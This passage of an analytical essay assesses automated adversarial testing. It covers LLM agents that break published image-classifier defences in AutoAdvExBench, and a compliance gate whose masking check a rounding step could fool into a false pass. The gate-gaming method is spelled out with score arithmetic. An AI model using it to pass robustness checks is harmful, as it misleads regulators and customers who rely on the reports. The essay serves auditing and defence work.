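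Some of the failures are weak evidence about the agents' skill at attacking. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Adversarially trained networks such as TRADES may also be robust enough that no attack within the budget could halve their accuracy, so a perfect score is probably impossible. On the other hand, attacks on several of the defences had been published, and the agents might have learned from them in training. Carlini and colleagues consider this a minor problem, since even giving the agent the attack paper did not raise its success rate much.

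The attacks were cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, and the results improved quickly. The first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, in March 2025, reported that the best agent broke 21% of real defences. The conference version that July (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for an ensemble of agents. The ensemble broke 87% of the course exercises.

The project's public table of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no attacking model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models have become much more capable since, so the 2025 figures are probably a floor for current agents. Agents automated some adaptive attacks for a few dollars each, so the claim that such attacks cannot be automated already looks too strong.

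Such an agent can serve as an inexpensive extra attacker in a gate and save an expert's time. Its failure to break a defence is little evidence that the defence is robust, because even the ensemble failed on 63% of the real defences, including some that people had already broken. An agent could also help with earlier steps by listing a system's components and proposing substitute derivatives, though the sum-of-pixels example shows why somebody has to test those proposals.

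Carlini and colleagues mention as a limitation of their benchmark that gradient-free attacks alone can often break a defence, without the white-box work they meant to measure. This is an advantage for a developer, because an agent that can only run the system and adjust a black-box search avoids the stages at which most of the attempts failed.

### A pass as compliance evidence

Talluri presents Auto-ART's gate as evidence for Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The article mentions adversarial examples, but the Act does not specify how to test for them. Talluri says the high-risk duties apply from August 2026, but "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

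A gate's output becomes risky when people who did not run the gate rely on it. The engineer may know that "no masking detected" means only that a gradient score was below 0.1, but a regulator or customer who reads it in a compliance report will probably take it to mean that the robustness figures are sound. If the system is flat, its zero gradient would produce both the lowest possible masking score and a high robust accuracy, and the report would show the two together.

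A developer could also easily produce such a report for a fragile network, using the kind of fine staircase that Goodfellow used against CLEVER. Suppose the developer adds a step that rounds each pixel to the nearest of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Images already saved in that format pass through unchanged, so the network is exactly as easy to fool with image files as before. But if the software returns the true derivative of the rounding, FOSC falls to zero, gradient attacks stop working, and RDI stays the same.

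Auto-ART's overall security score would improve too. It is 0.4 times accuracy, plus 0.4 times one minus the average attack success rate, plus 0.2 times the share of inputs with certified robustness. A network with 95% accuracy and no certified inputs scores 0.38 if all the attacks are gradient attacks that succeed every time. Adding the rounding step cuts the success rate to zero and raises the score to 0.78.

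The altered network would also meet the pass marks in Talluri's sample configuration, which are at least 40% robust accuracy, an attack success rate of at most 60% and no masking flag. Only an attack that doesn't need gradients could reveal the problem. Auto-ART's tests of semantic and spatial changes might include one, but the attacks it lists for limited pixel changes all need gradients.

This can happen unintentionally. A developer who adds the rounding step to match the format of stored images, or to save memory, would get the same improvement in the score and might reasonably believe the improvement is real. The developer also has less reason to question the score when a regulator or customer gives it more weight.

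Talluri also warns that the same model can appear robust or vulnerable depending on the testing method, and regards the lack of a required method as a risk. Requiring a gate would not remove that risk if the gate can pass systems it cannot test. A more useful record would list the components, state which of them gradient tests were valid for, and give the strongest attack, the number of inputs and the query budget. An entry might read "No failure found in 1,000 queries on each of 100 inputs; gradient tests not applicable because of JPEG compression". This is less reassuring than "pass", but an auditor can judge it and ask for more.

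The record also has to identify the version of every component. If a supplier replaces a smooth resizing function with one that rounds its output, the network's weights stay the same, but earlier evidence that gradient attacks work on the system no longer applies.
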